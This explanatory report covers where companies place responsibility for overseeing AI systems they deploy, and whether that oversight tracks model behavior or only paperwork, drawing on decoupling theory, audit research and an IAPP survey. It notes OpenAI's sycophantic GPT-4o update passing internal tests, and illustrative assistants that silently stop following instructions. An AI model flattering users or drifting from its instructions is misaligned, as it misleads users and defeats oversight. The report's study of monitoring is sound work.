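# Where companies place responsibility for AI safety, and whether that oversight follows what the AI does or only produces documents

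## Who can oversee an AI system that a company uses

Oversight of AI in a company is the work of deciding what an AI system may do there, watching what it does, and stepping in when it causes harm. Most companies that use AI rent a model from a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or use a freely downloadable model that a hosting firm runs for them, and connect it to their own customers, files and software. Such a company is a *deployer*, an organization that uses an AI system in its own work. Every deployer has to decide which department is responsible for the system's safety, such as security, compliance, legal, privacy, risk, engineering or a new unit. The *placement* of AI oversight is the department with primary responsibility and the executive it reports to.

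### What the buyer still controls

A provider tests its model before release without knowing what each customer will do with it. The deployer picks the task, so the same model may draft advertisements at one firm and answer patients at another. The deployer also decides what data the system can read, what it is permitted to do (such as view a calendar or send payments), and when a person checks the result. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle a safety question by studying the model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it takes skill to tell which. Under either view, the deployer is responsible for some of the safety work, and laws such as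 the EU's AI Act give some deployers duties of their own.

The model may also change after the purchase. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The provider might retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation, adjust a safety filter, or send requests to a different model under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on what they tell the public. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the safety document. At DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, a single model name covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. One person did the scoring, though a co-author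 audited the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, so a provider that changed nothing all year could still have scored zero on an item.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) at ten providers for changes over more than four months. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability, and a change to the model usually shifts those probabilities. Each hour the researchers sent the letter "x", recorded the probabilities for the first fragment of the reply, and compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved openly downloadable models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. New hardware can also shift the probabilities, and the method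 does not measure whether the answers got worse. When the researchers asked about the changes, two hosting firms declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. A deployer that rents an open model through a hosting firm has good reason not to assume that the model will stay the same.

A company may not easily notice when its AI system stops following instructions. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI, gives the illustrative case of a travel assistant that is told to recommend nonstop flights first but sometimes ignores the instruction after a quiet update. No error appears, customer satisfaction dips, and weeks pass before anyone sees the pattern. Monitoring that counts only errors and response times would miss the problem. The provider's own tests probably would too, since, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, a provider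 cannot anticipate the requirements of every application.

### The factory-gate fallacy

In *Don't Just Aim for Frontier Labs*, Delcourt (2026) argues that every organization that uses AI needs people with AI safety skills on its own staff. Delcourt, a cybersecurity practitioner at a software company, was writing for readers who assumed that anyone with those skills should work for a leading AI developer. The essay uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety is finished where the product is made.

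Much of the argument comes from the study of industrial accidents. The engineer Nancy Leveson traces accidents in complex systems mainly to a loss of control over how the parts interact, and those interactions fully exist only once the system runs in its real surroundings. In Jens Rasmussen's 1997 model, pressure to save money and effort moves working practices toward the edge of what is safe, usually without anyone deciding to move them, which is another reason to keep watching. A developer can see the prompts a customer sends but is unlikely to see that the customer's staff have stopped reading the answers. Delcourt adds that companies share models and vendors, so one large failure can reach many of them at once.

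The nearest precedent is in banking. SR 11-7, guidance that US regulators issued in 2011, required banks to manage the risk that the quantitative models they use are wrong or misused, whoever built them. It also called for *effective challenge*, which means critical review by people with the skill, independence and authority to force a change. Delcourt would scale the duty to the number of people a system affects. A tool that affects fewer than a thousand people a week would need one part-time owner with the power to halt it, while a system that affects more than a million would need an owner, a separate validator and internal audit.

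Delcourt concedes that some of the work belongs with developers. Studying a model's internal mechanisms requires access to them and a great deal of computing power, and developers see patterns of attack across most of their customers at once. The largest concession is that the developer's own testing and refusals must guard against capabilities that could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, because a deployer could not repair the damage afterward.

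Delcourt's argument about who can see the hazard is persuasive, but it offers weaker evidence that in-house staff prevent harm. Delcourt lists nine industries, including aviation and medical devices, that expect operators to manage safety themselves. Requiring companies to employ safety staff does not show that the staff are effective, however, and Delcourt calls the results of cybersecurity staffing poor. The essay also cites a 2026 survey of 2,527 business decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company. Of the organizations running AI agents for customer contact, 74% had shut one down or rolled one back, and the share rose to 81% among those with the most mature governance. Delcourt takes the difference to mean that organizations with mature governance see failures others overlook, but another possible explanation is that they run more agents, or riskier ones.

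Delcourt is flexible about where in the company the skill should sit, and considers the existing governance, risk and compliance team a fine first owner as long as it learns to reason about AI. How hard that is to learn depends on what the team was set up to look for.

### Security, compliance and safety

*Security* means stopping attackers. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish it from safety by whether the harm is intended. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, can catch accidental garbling. But a forger can alter the text and compute a new checksum, so detecting forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key. The two problems call for different tools and often for different experts. A medical AI system can be secure against data theft and still be unsafe because it is biased. Conversely,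 Qi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that measures which reduce accidental harm may not hold up against a determined attacker.

*Compliance* means meeting outside obligations, such as laws, contracts and industry standards, and being able to prove it. The *compliance function* is the department that turns those obligations into internal policies, training, checks and records.

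*Safety* means preventing harmful outcomes, including those with no attacker and no broken rule. Lin and colleagues use the word only for unintended harm. The wider meaning is more practical for a deployer, because bad medical advice hurts the patient whether a hacker or a software update produced it. Safety and security work also overlap, since hijacking a self-driving car can cause a crash and an attacker can exploit a model's predictable bias.

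Suppose a clinic instructs its AI telephone assistant to transfer every caller who mentions chest pain to a nurse. After an update, it transfers only nine in ten of them and reassures the rest. The security team gets no alert because nobody has broken into the system. No law or contract sets a rate for these transfers, and the clinic's risk assessment and training records are complete. Only someone who checks the conversations for harm would find the problem.

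Testing an AI's behavior doesn't guarantee that a company will catch its faults either. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company's behavioral tests before release "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

### What each department does and sees

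Arrangements differ from company to company, but the usual division of work is roughly this.

| Department | Main job | What normally reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects systems and data from attack and misuse, usually under a chief information security officer (CISO) | Login and network records, alerts, access rights, lists of software flaws |
| Compliance | Turns outside rules into policies, training and checks | Policies, training records, signed declarations, reports of violations |
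| Legal | Interprets the law, negotiates contracts, handles disputes | Contracts, provider terms, claims, letters from regulators |
| Privacy | Controls the use of personal data | Data inventories, privacy assessments, requests to see or delete data |
| Risk | Ranks threats to the company and follows up on them | The risk register (a running list of threats and their owners), incident reports |
| Internal audit | Checks independently whether controls work | Whatever it asks for, usually as samples and at intervals |
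| Engineering | Builds, connects and maintains systems | Prompts, outputs, test results, error logs, version settings |

Of these departments, only engineering routinely sees an AI system's answers. The staff who use the system see them too, one case at a time. Any other department can get access, and a security team may already collect prompts to look for attacks, but someone has to arrange that access and read what comes in.

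Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, consider it a mistake to look for a single owner. Writing for the consulting firm Crowe, they would make the business unit answer for the system's performance and for whether its use is appropriate. Technology staff would test it and watch for drift, compliance or legal would review fairness and regulatory fit, and the risk team would track incidents and coordinate repairs. They quote participants in a webinar for financial firms, including one whose AI committee had nobody willing to sign off on risk. These are anecdotes from a firm that sells governance advice, but the failure they describe, in which each team thought another had taken responsibility, is plausible. Companies that divide the duties still have to decide where to place responsibility, and Minard and Mellendorf want them to name in advance who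 can stop which system and under what conditions.

Whether that person will use the power depends partly on the *reporting line*, meaning which executive or board a department's head answers to. The superior typically sets the budget, judges the work and hears bad news first. If a CISO reports to the executive in charge of technology projects, a warning that would delay a project goes first to the person who wants it finished. A CISO who also has a direct line to the board can take the warning there.

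### The three lines model

Many companies divide risk work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) introduced in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". The first line is the managers and staff who run an activity and own its risks. The second line is specialists, such as risk or compliance staff, who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which independently judges how well the whole arrangement works. At the clinic, the team that runs the telephone assistant would be the first line. A risk officer who reviews its test results and can object to them would be the second, and the auditors would later check whether those reviews took place and did any good.

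The IIA's *Statements of Position* replaced the IIA's position paper with a new text on July 8, 2026. The earlier paper described the lines as roles, not boxes on an organization chart. One team may play both first- and second-line roles. Second-line specialists belong to management, so they are never fully independent of it, even if they report to the board. Internal audit answers to the board, which hires and fires the head of audit. It may not vouch for work it has recently run, so a company that put its auditors in charge of AI oversight would need someone else to audit that oversight.

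The three lines model is less helpful in choosing among the other departments. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, notes that information security runs controls and advises and challenges other teams, which puts it in both the first and second lines. Marks, a longtime critic of the model, asks what board decision the 2026 version would change. A company can assign all three lines for an AI system without having anyone read the system's answers. IANS Research's *How to Apply the Three Lines of Defense* (2025) warns that companies can end up with "a paperwork exercise" when they lay the model over their existing practices.

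### Behavioral tracking

A counterfactual test shows whether oversight follows what the AI does or only its documents. In the clinic example, the test keeps the policy, risk assessment, contract and model name on the invoice the same, and changes only the assistant's behavior, so that it passes on nine in ten callers with chest pain instead of all of them. If the people responsible would find out and act on the change, the oversight has *behavioral tracking*, at least for that behavior. If their next quarterly report would read the same either way, it does not.

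An engineer may notice that an AI assistant's behavior has changed but lack the authority to switch it off, while a compliance chief who has that authority never hears of the change. The department in charge does not need to read every log, as long as someone reliably sends it the results. The results also need to arrive quickly, because a clinic that learns of a change six weeks later has tracked the assistant's behavior only weakly.

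Some methods for overseeing a deployed AI system already exist. *AI Assurance* recommends continuously sending the system a fixed set of test prompts, scoring the answers and raising an alarm when quality falls below a threshold. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes written rules for what the model may do in a given product, and a gate that blocks an update until it passes. The gate works only for updates that the deployer can refuse. If a provider changes the model without changing its address, the deployer can only detect the change and then restrict or withdraw the system.

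Two clinics can have identical paperwork, yet only one of them calls the provider when the assistant's behavior changes. Inspecting their files would not reveal this difference. A deployer needs to work out which department would be likely to make that call if it were responsible for oversight, and what access, skill and authority that department would require.

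## Theory: why formal rules and actual practice come apart

A company can describe its AI oversight in a policy and an organization chart but oversee its AI differently, or hardly at all. Sociologists call this *decoupling*, a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure and what it does or achieves. The idea came out of 1970s research on schools, hospitals and government agencies. It explains how such a gap can last for years without anyone lying, and it gives some grounds for guessing where in a company one is likely to appear.

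### Structures that outsiders expect

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organizations have so many departments, policies and programs. Researchers who went inside organizations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to catch anything. These findings challenged the usual explanation, which went back to the sociologist Max Weber, that organizations with formal rules outcompete the rest because such rules are the best way to coordinate complicated work. If the formal structure was not coordinating the work, efficiency could not fully explain why it existed.

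Meyer and Rowan looked for the explanation outside the organization, in the laws, courts, professions, universities and public opinion that help define what a proper organization contains. They call these shared prescriptions "myths" because people take them for granted as the rational way to do something, whatever their effect on the work. A myth in this sense may well be true. Safety is one of their examples. Once the public regards safety as a recognized field with its own experts, an organization needs safety rules, a safety department and safety programs. It needs No Smoking signs whether or not anyone enforces them, because an organization without them looks negligent. Economic forecasts similarly reassure investors even if nobody reads them, and when a plan fails, managers can point to them as proof that they decided prudently.

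An organization that adopts the expected structures can more easily get money, staff and the benefit of the doubt, but often nobody can tell whether those structures do any good. Meyer and Rowan observe that accountants cannot easily measure what a safety department contributes to a company's products, so they assume the department is necessary and value it at the going rate for such departments elsewhere.

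The expected structures then get in the way of the work. Some cost money and produce nothing. General rules fit particular cases badly, as when the official curriculum does not suit the children in the room. The rules also come from different parts of society and contradict one another, so several professions can claim authority over the same job in an organization. Today, for example, the legal, privacy and security departments may each consider the same AI system theirs.

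Meyer and Rowan consider how an organization can respond when formal rules conflict with its work. If it refuses the rules, it loses support, and if it follows them rigidly, it cannot deal with the outside world. Admitting that its structure does not match its work would discredit the structure, and promising reform concedes that the present arrangement is inadequate. The stable solution is to keep the structure but let the work proceed independently of it. Managers delegate tasks to professionals and do not inspect the work closely. Goals become vague, so that a hospital's job is to treat patients rather than cure them, and figures on results disappear. Staff settle practical problems among themselves, sometimes by breaking the rules.

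Such an organization holds together because people assume that everyone is doing their job, which Meyer and Rowan call the "logic of confidence". A serious inspection breaks that assumption, lowers morale and may reveal something embarrassing, so these organizations inspect rarely or only ceremonially. Outsiders such as boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies cooperate because they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to check the work.

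Suppose the clinic with the AI telephone assistant has a policy, a risk assessment and a named owner for the system. The board sees all three and assumes that the owner is watching the calls. The owner assumes that the technical staff would report a problem, and the technical staff assume that medical staff read the transcripts. Reading fifty transcripts a week would be enough to show how the assistant handles calls. Everyone involved is honest, but no one suggests doing this, partly because it would look like distrust and partly because the clinic might have to explain what it found.

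Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They also take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. And they do not expect the same gap between rules and practice everywhere. Where buyers can easily judge the product, they demand the right to inspect it, and an organization's survival depends on efficiency. Customers and governments can examine every car that a manufacturer sells, but they have no comparable way to examine what a high school has produced. An organization's position can also change, because people can redefine its product so that it becomes easier or harder to judge.

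The 1977 article has six propositions and no data. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews 60 later articles, and some of the studies it summarizes show that power within a company affects the size of the gap between policy and practice. Westphal and Zajac examined 412 American companies with programs to buy back their own shares and found that companies were more likely not to carry out the program when top executives had power over the board. Fiss and Zajac studied 112 German firms that had declared a new commitment to shareholders and found a smaller gap where powerful people were committed to the change. These results are about finance, but they give a reason to care which executive the head of AI oversight reports to.

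### Following the rule and missing the goal

Meyer and Rowan describe organizations that adopt a rule but don't carry it out, which is called *policy–practice decoupling*. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that scholars focused so heavily on this problem that they overlooked a more common and more consequential one. This is *means–ends decoupling*, in which people carry out the rule faithfully but it does little for its intended goal.

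Suppose the clinic's policy requires a monthly review of call transcripts. If nobody does the review, the clinic's practice doesn't follow its policy. If an employee does it every month, but only confirms that each call began with the required privacy notice and files a report without checking what happened to callers with chest pain, the clinic has followed its policy but learned nothing about the danger to those callers. In either case, the clinic could use its paperwork for *ceremonial compliance*, which is activity that makes an organization look compliant to outsiders without changing the conduct or outcome the rule addresses. In the second case, the staff may sincerely believe that they are keeping patients safe.

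Bromley and Powell think that demands for accountability and transparency push organizations from ignoring their policies toward following policies that may not achieve their purpose. An organization that nobody checks can adopt a policy without acting on it. Once auditors, funders or regulators ask for evidence, it has to act on the policy. But if nobody can tell whether the policy achieves its purpose, they can only confirm that people followed it. Bromley and Powell expect monitoring such work to make the organization more complicated, keep it constantly reforming, and draw resources away from its main goals.

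The two kinds of decoupling therefore occur under different conditions. In Jabbouri and colleagues' summary, rules go unused where monitoring, evaluation and penalties are weak. Rules that people follow to no effect are typical where monitoring is strong but the link between the activity and the result is unclear. Bromley and Powell's first kind, unused rules, can also come from a lack of capacity, as when a company intends to test its AI system every week but has nobody who knows how.

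*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) examines voluntary sustainability standards, such as those for farming and forestry, in opaque fields, where observers have trouble seeing what people do, working out what causes what, and measuring the results. These conditions make it hard to tell whether following the rules achieves their purpose. Uniform rules with firm incentives make producers more likely to comply, but they may suit local conditions so poorly that compliance does not protect the forest. Looser rules let producers use judgment about how to meet the goal, but also make evasion easier. A regulator or head office that reduces the decoupling of rules from practice can therefore worsen the decoupling of practice from results, and vice versa.

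*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) follows an international development organization, called TDO in the paper, that worked on energy, food, water and poverty in Asia. Donors had begun to worry about whether aid money was well spent, so the head office in Britain required every office to report how many "beneficiaries" it had. The Asian office took the new system seriously. It had been good at designing small projects to suit particular places, but now it repeated existing projects to add a few thousand names to the total. It avoided advocacy work because the people helped by a policy change are hard to count and the benefits arrive years later. Counting toilets replaced the goal of better health, and the number of toilets rose with hardly any evidence that local people were healthier. The director for Asian operations told the researchers, "In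 the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure".

This is only one organization, and the toilets may have done some good even though the evidence of better health is weak. An external evaluation described the same shift toward repeated projects, so the account does not rest on one unhappy director. The case also shows that staff can see the problem and carry on, because the count kept donations coming.

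Ramoglou and colleagues argue that policymakers sometimes promote a ritual while silently expecting people to go through the motions and get on with their real work. They think an office that does not share this unspoken understanding can harm itself by obeying. The advice that follows, to be more open about which rules are for show, may suit an aid charity burdened with a bad statistic. It would be dangerous for AI oversight, where nobody may otherwise be doing the work the rule was meant to bring about.

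Bromley and Powell reviewed existing research and did not measure how common each kind of decoupling was in different decades, so their larger claim of a historical shift is a plausible reading of the literature. Outside pressure also does not always work as expected. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) used a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies to study community policing practices separately from the policies that support them. The data did not support the idea that powerful outsiders could press agencies to adopt the policies more aggressively as the practices became common. That result concerns the adoption of policies and leaves open what happens once auditors begin to check them.

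Some scholars doubt that the newer concept belongs to the same theory, as in Haack and Schoeneborn's (2014) reply to Wijen, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* One difficulty is that someone has to define the goal before anyone can judge that an organization missed it, and Meyer and Rowan had already warned that people define an organization's output socially. This difficulty varies across AI systems. Almost everyone would agree that a caller with chest pain should reach a nurse, but people disagree much more about what makes a loan decision fair, and a lender could satisfy one definition while failing another.

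*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, examines how companies keep the second gap small. It urges researchers to go beyond checking whether companies carry out their programs and to examine how those programs affect the environment and society. The same advice applies to anyone assessing AI oversight, because a completed review is evidence of activity, but judging its effect requires knowing what happened to the callers.

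### How companies fill in a vague law

Meyer and Rowan treat the expected structures as something organizations receive from their surroundings, although they note that powerful organizations also shape those surroundings. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) explains how organizations shape the law, using the case of American employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination at work in very general terms and did not specify what employers had to do to comply.

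Personnel managers and lawyers responded with measures they knew how to build, such as written policies, training and internal grievance procedures. These spread between employers through professional networks and journals until a responsible company was expected to have them. In the process, questions of legal rights became questions of good management, which Edelman calls managerialization. A personnel office might, for instance, treat a discrimination complaint as a personality clash to smooth over. Judges then increasingly accepted the employers' measures as evidence of compliance. Edelman calls the whole process *legal endogeneity* because part of the law's meaning comes from inside the organizations it is supposed to regulate.

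In a review quoted by the book's publisher, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identifies the factors that encourage symbolic compliance in Edelman's account: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Krawiec finds all of them in financial regulation, and they are easy to find in AI as well. A law that requires suitable human oversight of an AI system leaves companies to decide much of what that means, and lawyers, consultants and software vendors sell ways to meet the requirement. If their products become the norm, a company could meet the accepted standard without anyone having shown that the standard catches a misbehaving system.

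Turning law into management routine can also help. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, accepts that civil rights law may do little to reduce inequality at work once managers have reshaped it, but argues that this reshaping is not always harmful. A vague duty has no effect until it becomes someone's weekly task. Edelman's theory gives a reason to be suspicious of structures that companies invented for themselves, but each one still has to be judged by what it does.

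### Auditing what can be audited

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, used the phrase "audit society" for the spread of auditing, from the 1980s onward, beyond company accounts into hospitals, universities and government. A summary of his research for REF, Britain's periodic assessment of university research, describes how organizations changed themselves so that others could audit and inspect them, largely by creating more numerical measures of performance. It also describes a gap between what the new audits were supposed to do and what they could do. "Value for money" audits, for example, were supposed to establish whether public policies were effective, but they tended to look at cost and measurable output.

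An auditor who visits for a week usually cannot tell whether a program has made people better off, but can tell whether a form has a signature. The auditor asks for the form, and the next year the staff have it ready. Eventually they arrange the work itself so that it leaves the right records. Power's later paper, *Modelling the Microfoundations of the Audit Society*, gives a central place to the "audit trail", the chain of records that lets an outsider reconstruct what happened.

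A good audit trail for an AI system may be easy to produce and still be weak evidence of safety. Suppose an insurer requires an employee to approve each letter that its AI system drafts, and the software keeps a complete log of who approved each letter and when. An employee who clicks "approve" after two seconds leaves the same entry as one who reads every line, unless someone examines the times. To find out whether the approvals work, an auditor would have to slip faulty letters into the queue and count how many the employees reject.

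In *There Is No Such Thing as Audit Society*, Maltby grants that the 1994 essay that introduced Power's phrase was extraordinarily successful for an academic paper about auditing, but she rejects the idea that it can describe a whole society. For AI oversight, Power's narrower claim about auditors matters more than his claim about society, and anyone can check it by looking at what a particular audit examines. For example, an audit that replays test prompts and scores the answers does not fit his description.

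### Faking, muddling and rules that become real

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, investigated whether companies that decouple policy from practice usually do so deliberately. They studied 17 multinational companies in seven industries, all with policies on corporate social responsibility. They grouped the companies in twos and threes by industry, size and international reach, so that each group had at least one company that carried out its policy and one that mostly did not. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and union officials. They checked the interviews against company documents and the scores of three rating agencies, then looked for combinations of conditions associated with carrying out the policy or neglecting it.

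Crilly and colleagues found two routes to decoupling, the gap between formal policy and actual practice. When outsiders could not see what went on inside a company, managers responded deliberately. Some exploited this to fake compliance, while others saw an advantage in being trustworthy and had reason to let outsiders in. The gap was unplanned when outsiders could see well enough but wanted incompatible things. Managers in different units then interpreted the situation differently and improvised, so their practices were inconsistent. The researchers call this "muddling through", and it depended on how far the managers agreed about what was being asked of them.

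The researchers did not study AI, and they picked companies in order to have both successes and failures, so the sample cannot show how common either route is. Still, the two routes call for different remedies. If managers are faking, outsiders need a better view of the work. If managers are muddling, the company first has to decide what its rule requires, because more inspections may only add to the confusion. Both could happen in AI oversight, because customers cannot see who reads the logs, and because within one company the sales team may want fast answers, the lawyers cautious ones and the privacy team fewer stored conversations to review.

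Decoupling may also be temporary. Jabbouri and colleagues include two studies of rules that existed only on paper at first but were later followed. In one, András Tilcsik used interviews and archives from 2004 to 2008 to study a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a formal procedure for distributing public money but at first did not base its decisions on it. To keep up the appearance of a modern procedure, the agency needed people who understood it, so it hired some. The new employees believed in the procedure and began to use it as they gained numbers and influence. Tilcsik concludes that the beliefs of powerful leaders affect both how wide the gap between rules and practice is and whether it lasts.

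Tim Hallett observed a similar change during fieldwork in American urban elementary education from 1999 to 2001. Schools had long been a standard example of decoupling, because teachers did as they thought best regardless of official standards. Under growing pressure for accountability, administrators began to enforce the standards in the classroom, which Hallett calls "recoupling". Teachers could no longer work without intervention, and this caused turmoil.

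Both studies weaken the claim that an empty structure always stays empty. A company might appoint a head of AI governance mainly to reassure its customers, and that person might then insist on seeing the logs. Tilcsik's case suggests that this depends on hiring people who know how to do the work and on whether they gain power. Hallett's case suggests that staff who are used to working without supervision may resent it. It also leaves open whether the enforced rule is a good one, because recoupling brings practice into line with the rule but can reveal that the rule doesn't achieve its purpose.

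### Can more governance mean less control?

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) extends decoupling theory to AI. In the classic theory, formal structure becomes separated from the work and has little effect on it. Frimpong proposes that in organizations that depend heavily on AI, adding structure can reduce control. The paper distinguishes governance formalization, meaning visible committees, policies and roles, from governance control, meaning the actual ability to change or stop what an AI system does. It suggests that under regulatory pressure, formalization can increase while control decreases.

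Frimpong gives four mechanisms:

- Authority fragments as compliance, legal, risk, ethics, security and audit each receive a share of the oversight, until nobody clearly has the power to decide.
- Symbolic bodies multiply, such as advisory committees without a veto.
- Control moves outside the company, to the vendors that supply the models and the tools for complying with the rules.
- Decisions slow down, because each intervention needs more approvals and the people involved fear liability.

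Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest where AI systems are complex, organizations depend heavily on vendors and internal authority was already weak, as may be the case in some banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies. Frimpong distinguishes this idea from Power's by focusing on who ends up able to act rather than on what organizations come to know through procedures.

The hypothesis is untested, and Frimpong's conceptual paper presents its propositions as a starting point for research. Some need work before anyone could test them. One is that organizations with a lot of formal governance and little concentrated authority are more likely to suffer inversion, but Frimpong's signs of inversion include formal governance combined with weak authority, so the claim is close to true by definition. It is also hard to attribute companies' limited view of vendors' models to regulation. Companies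 rent models mainly because building them is expensive, and they would be unable to see the models' inner workings with or without a compliance department. The ideas of fragmentation and delay are more useful because they suggest that any company could measure how long it takes from the first sign that an AI system is misbehaving until someone restricts it.

A regulation could also strengthen both formal structure and control if it required a named person to have the power to halt a system, and if an inspector tested that power with a drill. Frimpong does not oppose regulation and recommends concentrated veto power, technical access and clear routes for raising an alarm.

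### Predictions for AI oversight

These theories are useful here only if some possible finding would count against them. Documents alone cannot test them, so the evidence must also show what the AI system does, or what its overseers notice and change. The predictions below apply the theories to companies that deploy AI. The first four follow fairly directly from the literature on decoupling, and the fifth is an inference from that literature about where companies place responsibility. The last three come from the objections and from Frimpong's extension.

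1. Outside pressure will predict how much formal AI governance a company has better than its actual use of AI does. Companies that face regulators, large customers or worried investors will have more committees, policies and job titles than companies with equally risky systems and no such audience. It would count against this if the amount of structure followed the number and danger of the AI systems, whoever was watching.

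2. Where outsiders check documents and do not check outputs, oversight will usually lack behavioral tracking. The people responsible will learn of a change in the AI system from a complaint, an accident or a journalist. If researchers secretly altered such systems, and the responsible departments regularly found out and acted within days, the prediction would fail.

3. As audits and penalties become stricter, companies will break their own AI policies less often, but harm will not fall by nearly as much. Effort will move toward whatever the audits count, such as completed training or signed assessments. A matching fall in harmful incidents would be evidence that the rules work. If companies went on ignoring their policies despite strict audits, Bromley and Powell's account of the shift from one kind of decoupling to the other would be in trouble.

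4. The gap will be narrower where people can easily judge the AI's output. A company should notice sooner that its coding assistant writes programs that crash than that its hiring tool ranks applicants unfairly. Equally slow detection in both cases would tell against Meyer and Rowan's distinction between work that outsiders can evaluate and work that they cannot.

5. Oversight will drift furthest toward documents in departments whose outside audience reads documents. On that reasoning, a compliance function is at greater risk than an engineering team whose users complain when the system fails. Security should fall somewhere between them, because auditors read its records but attackers test its defenses. Suppose companies gave compliance-led and engineering-led teams the same access, skills and authority, and the two noticed changes in behavior equally fast. Placement would then matter less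 than this argument implies, and the resources that come with a placement would matter more.

6. Much of the gap will be unplanned. Where customers, regulators and managers want different things from an AI system, units of the same company will apply its AI policy in different ways, and interviews will turn up confusion more often than concealment. Evidence that executives knew of the gap and kept it in place across the whole company would point to faking.

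7. Some AI governance units that began as window dressing will become effective, mainly where the company hires people with technical skill and a powerful executive backs them. Units that had both for several years and still never changed or stopped a system would count against this. So would units that became effective without either.

8. If Frimpong is right, companies that add oversight bodies in response to regulation will take longer to restrict a misbehaving AI system than they did before, even after allowing for the growing number and complexity of their systems. If response times stayed the same, the new bodies would at worst be useless, which ordinary decoupling theory already covers. Shorter times would contradict the hypothesis.

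## Surveys of where companies have put AI oversight

No single department led AI oversight at even a quarter of organizations in the most detailed public survey on this subject, IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). IAPP is an association of privacy professionals that also certifies people in AI governance, and Credo AI sells AI governance software. In the spring of 2024, IAPP put 25 questions about AI governance to more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, about two-thirds of whom worked for organizations headquartered in North America. Respondents named the department primarily responsible for AI governance and the executive its most senior employee ultimately reported to.

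| Department with primary responsibility | Share of respondents | Most common superior of the senior AI governance employee |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | General counsel (34%) |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | General counsel (56%) |
| IT | 17% | Chief information officer (43%) |
| Data governance | 10% | Chief executive (24%) |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | General counsel or chief compliance officer (26% each) |
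| Security | 5% | Chief information security officer (29%) |

Risk management and executive leadership each had primary responsibility for AI governance at 4% of organizations, and very few organizations had a separate department for it. Wherever AI governance was placed, it most often reported to the general counsel (the company's top lawyer, 23%), the chief executive (17%) or the chief information officer (who runs IT, 14%). Only 6% of respondents named the chief information security officer, and 4% named the chief risk officer. Many more departments take part in AI governance than lead it. For example, security had primary responsibility at 5% of organizations, but 53% of respondents said it had or would have an additional role.

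Companies often seem to have placed AI oversight by historical accident. At Randstad, a staffing company that IAPP and Credo AI profile, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice, in 2018, that more advanced analytics might raise legal problems. The program later moved further from IT after a chief technology officer left. IBM extended a system that its privacy office had built to track privacy assessments. IAPP and Credo AI suspect that executives also place AI governance in whichever part of the company they already control. These reasons have little to do with who is best placed to notice that an AI system has changed.

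Sixty-one percent of respondents cited a lack of tangible metrics as an obstacle to reporting on AI governance. This complaint was about governance metrics, which a company could produce by counting completed training courses, so it does not show that these respondents were unable to monitor their AI systems. The complaint was spread almost evenly across departments. Privacy-led organizations made up 22% of the sample and 23% of those citing the problem, while IT-led organizations made up 17% and 16%. If one department were much better at measuring its own work, these shares should have differed more.

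### The case for privacy and ethics departments

IAPP and Credo AI conclude that privacy departments and ethics and compliance departments are "better candidates" to lead, and that IT and internal audit are poor ones. They base this on a survey question about confidence in complying with the EU AI Act. Overall, 52% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident, compared with 67% where privacy led, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led.

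The survey measured respondents' confidence in complying with the EU AI Act, not whether they complied or what their AI systems did. It was conducted before the Act entered into force in August 2024, so no regulator had yet tested their answers.

The comparison between departments is also lopsided. If most respondents were privacy professionals, as IAPP's membership suggests, those at privacy-led organizations were rating their own department's work, while those at IT-led organizations were rating another department's. Confidence at the privacy-led organizations may come from knowing European data law well, but it may also come from respondents thinking well of their own team.

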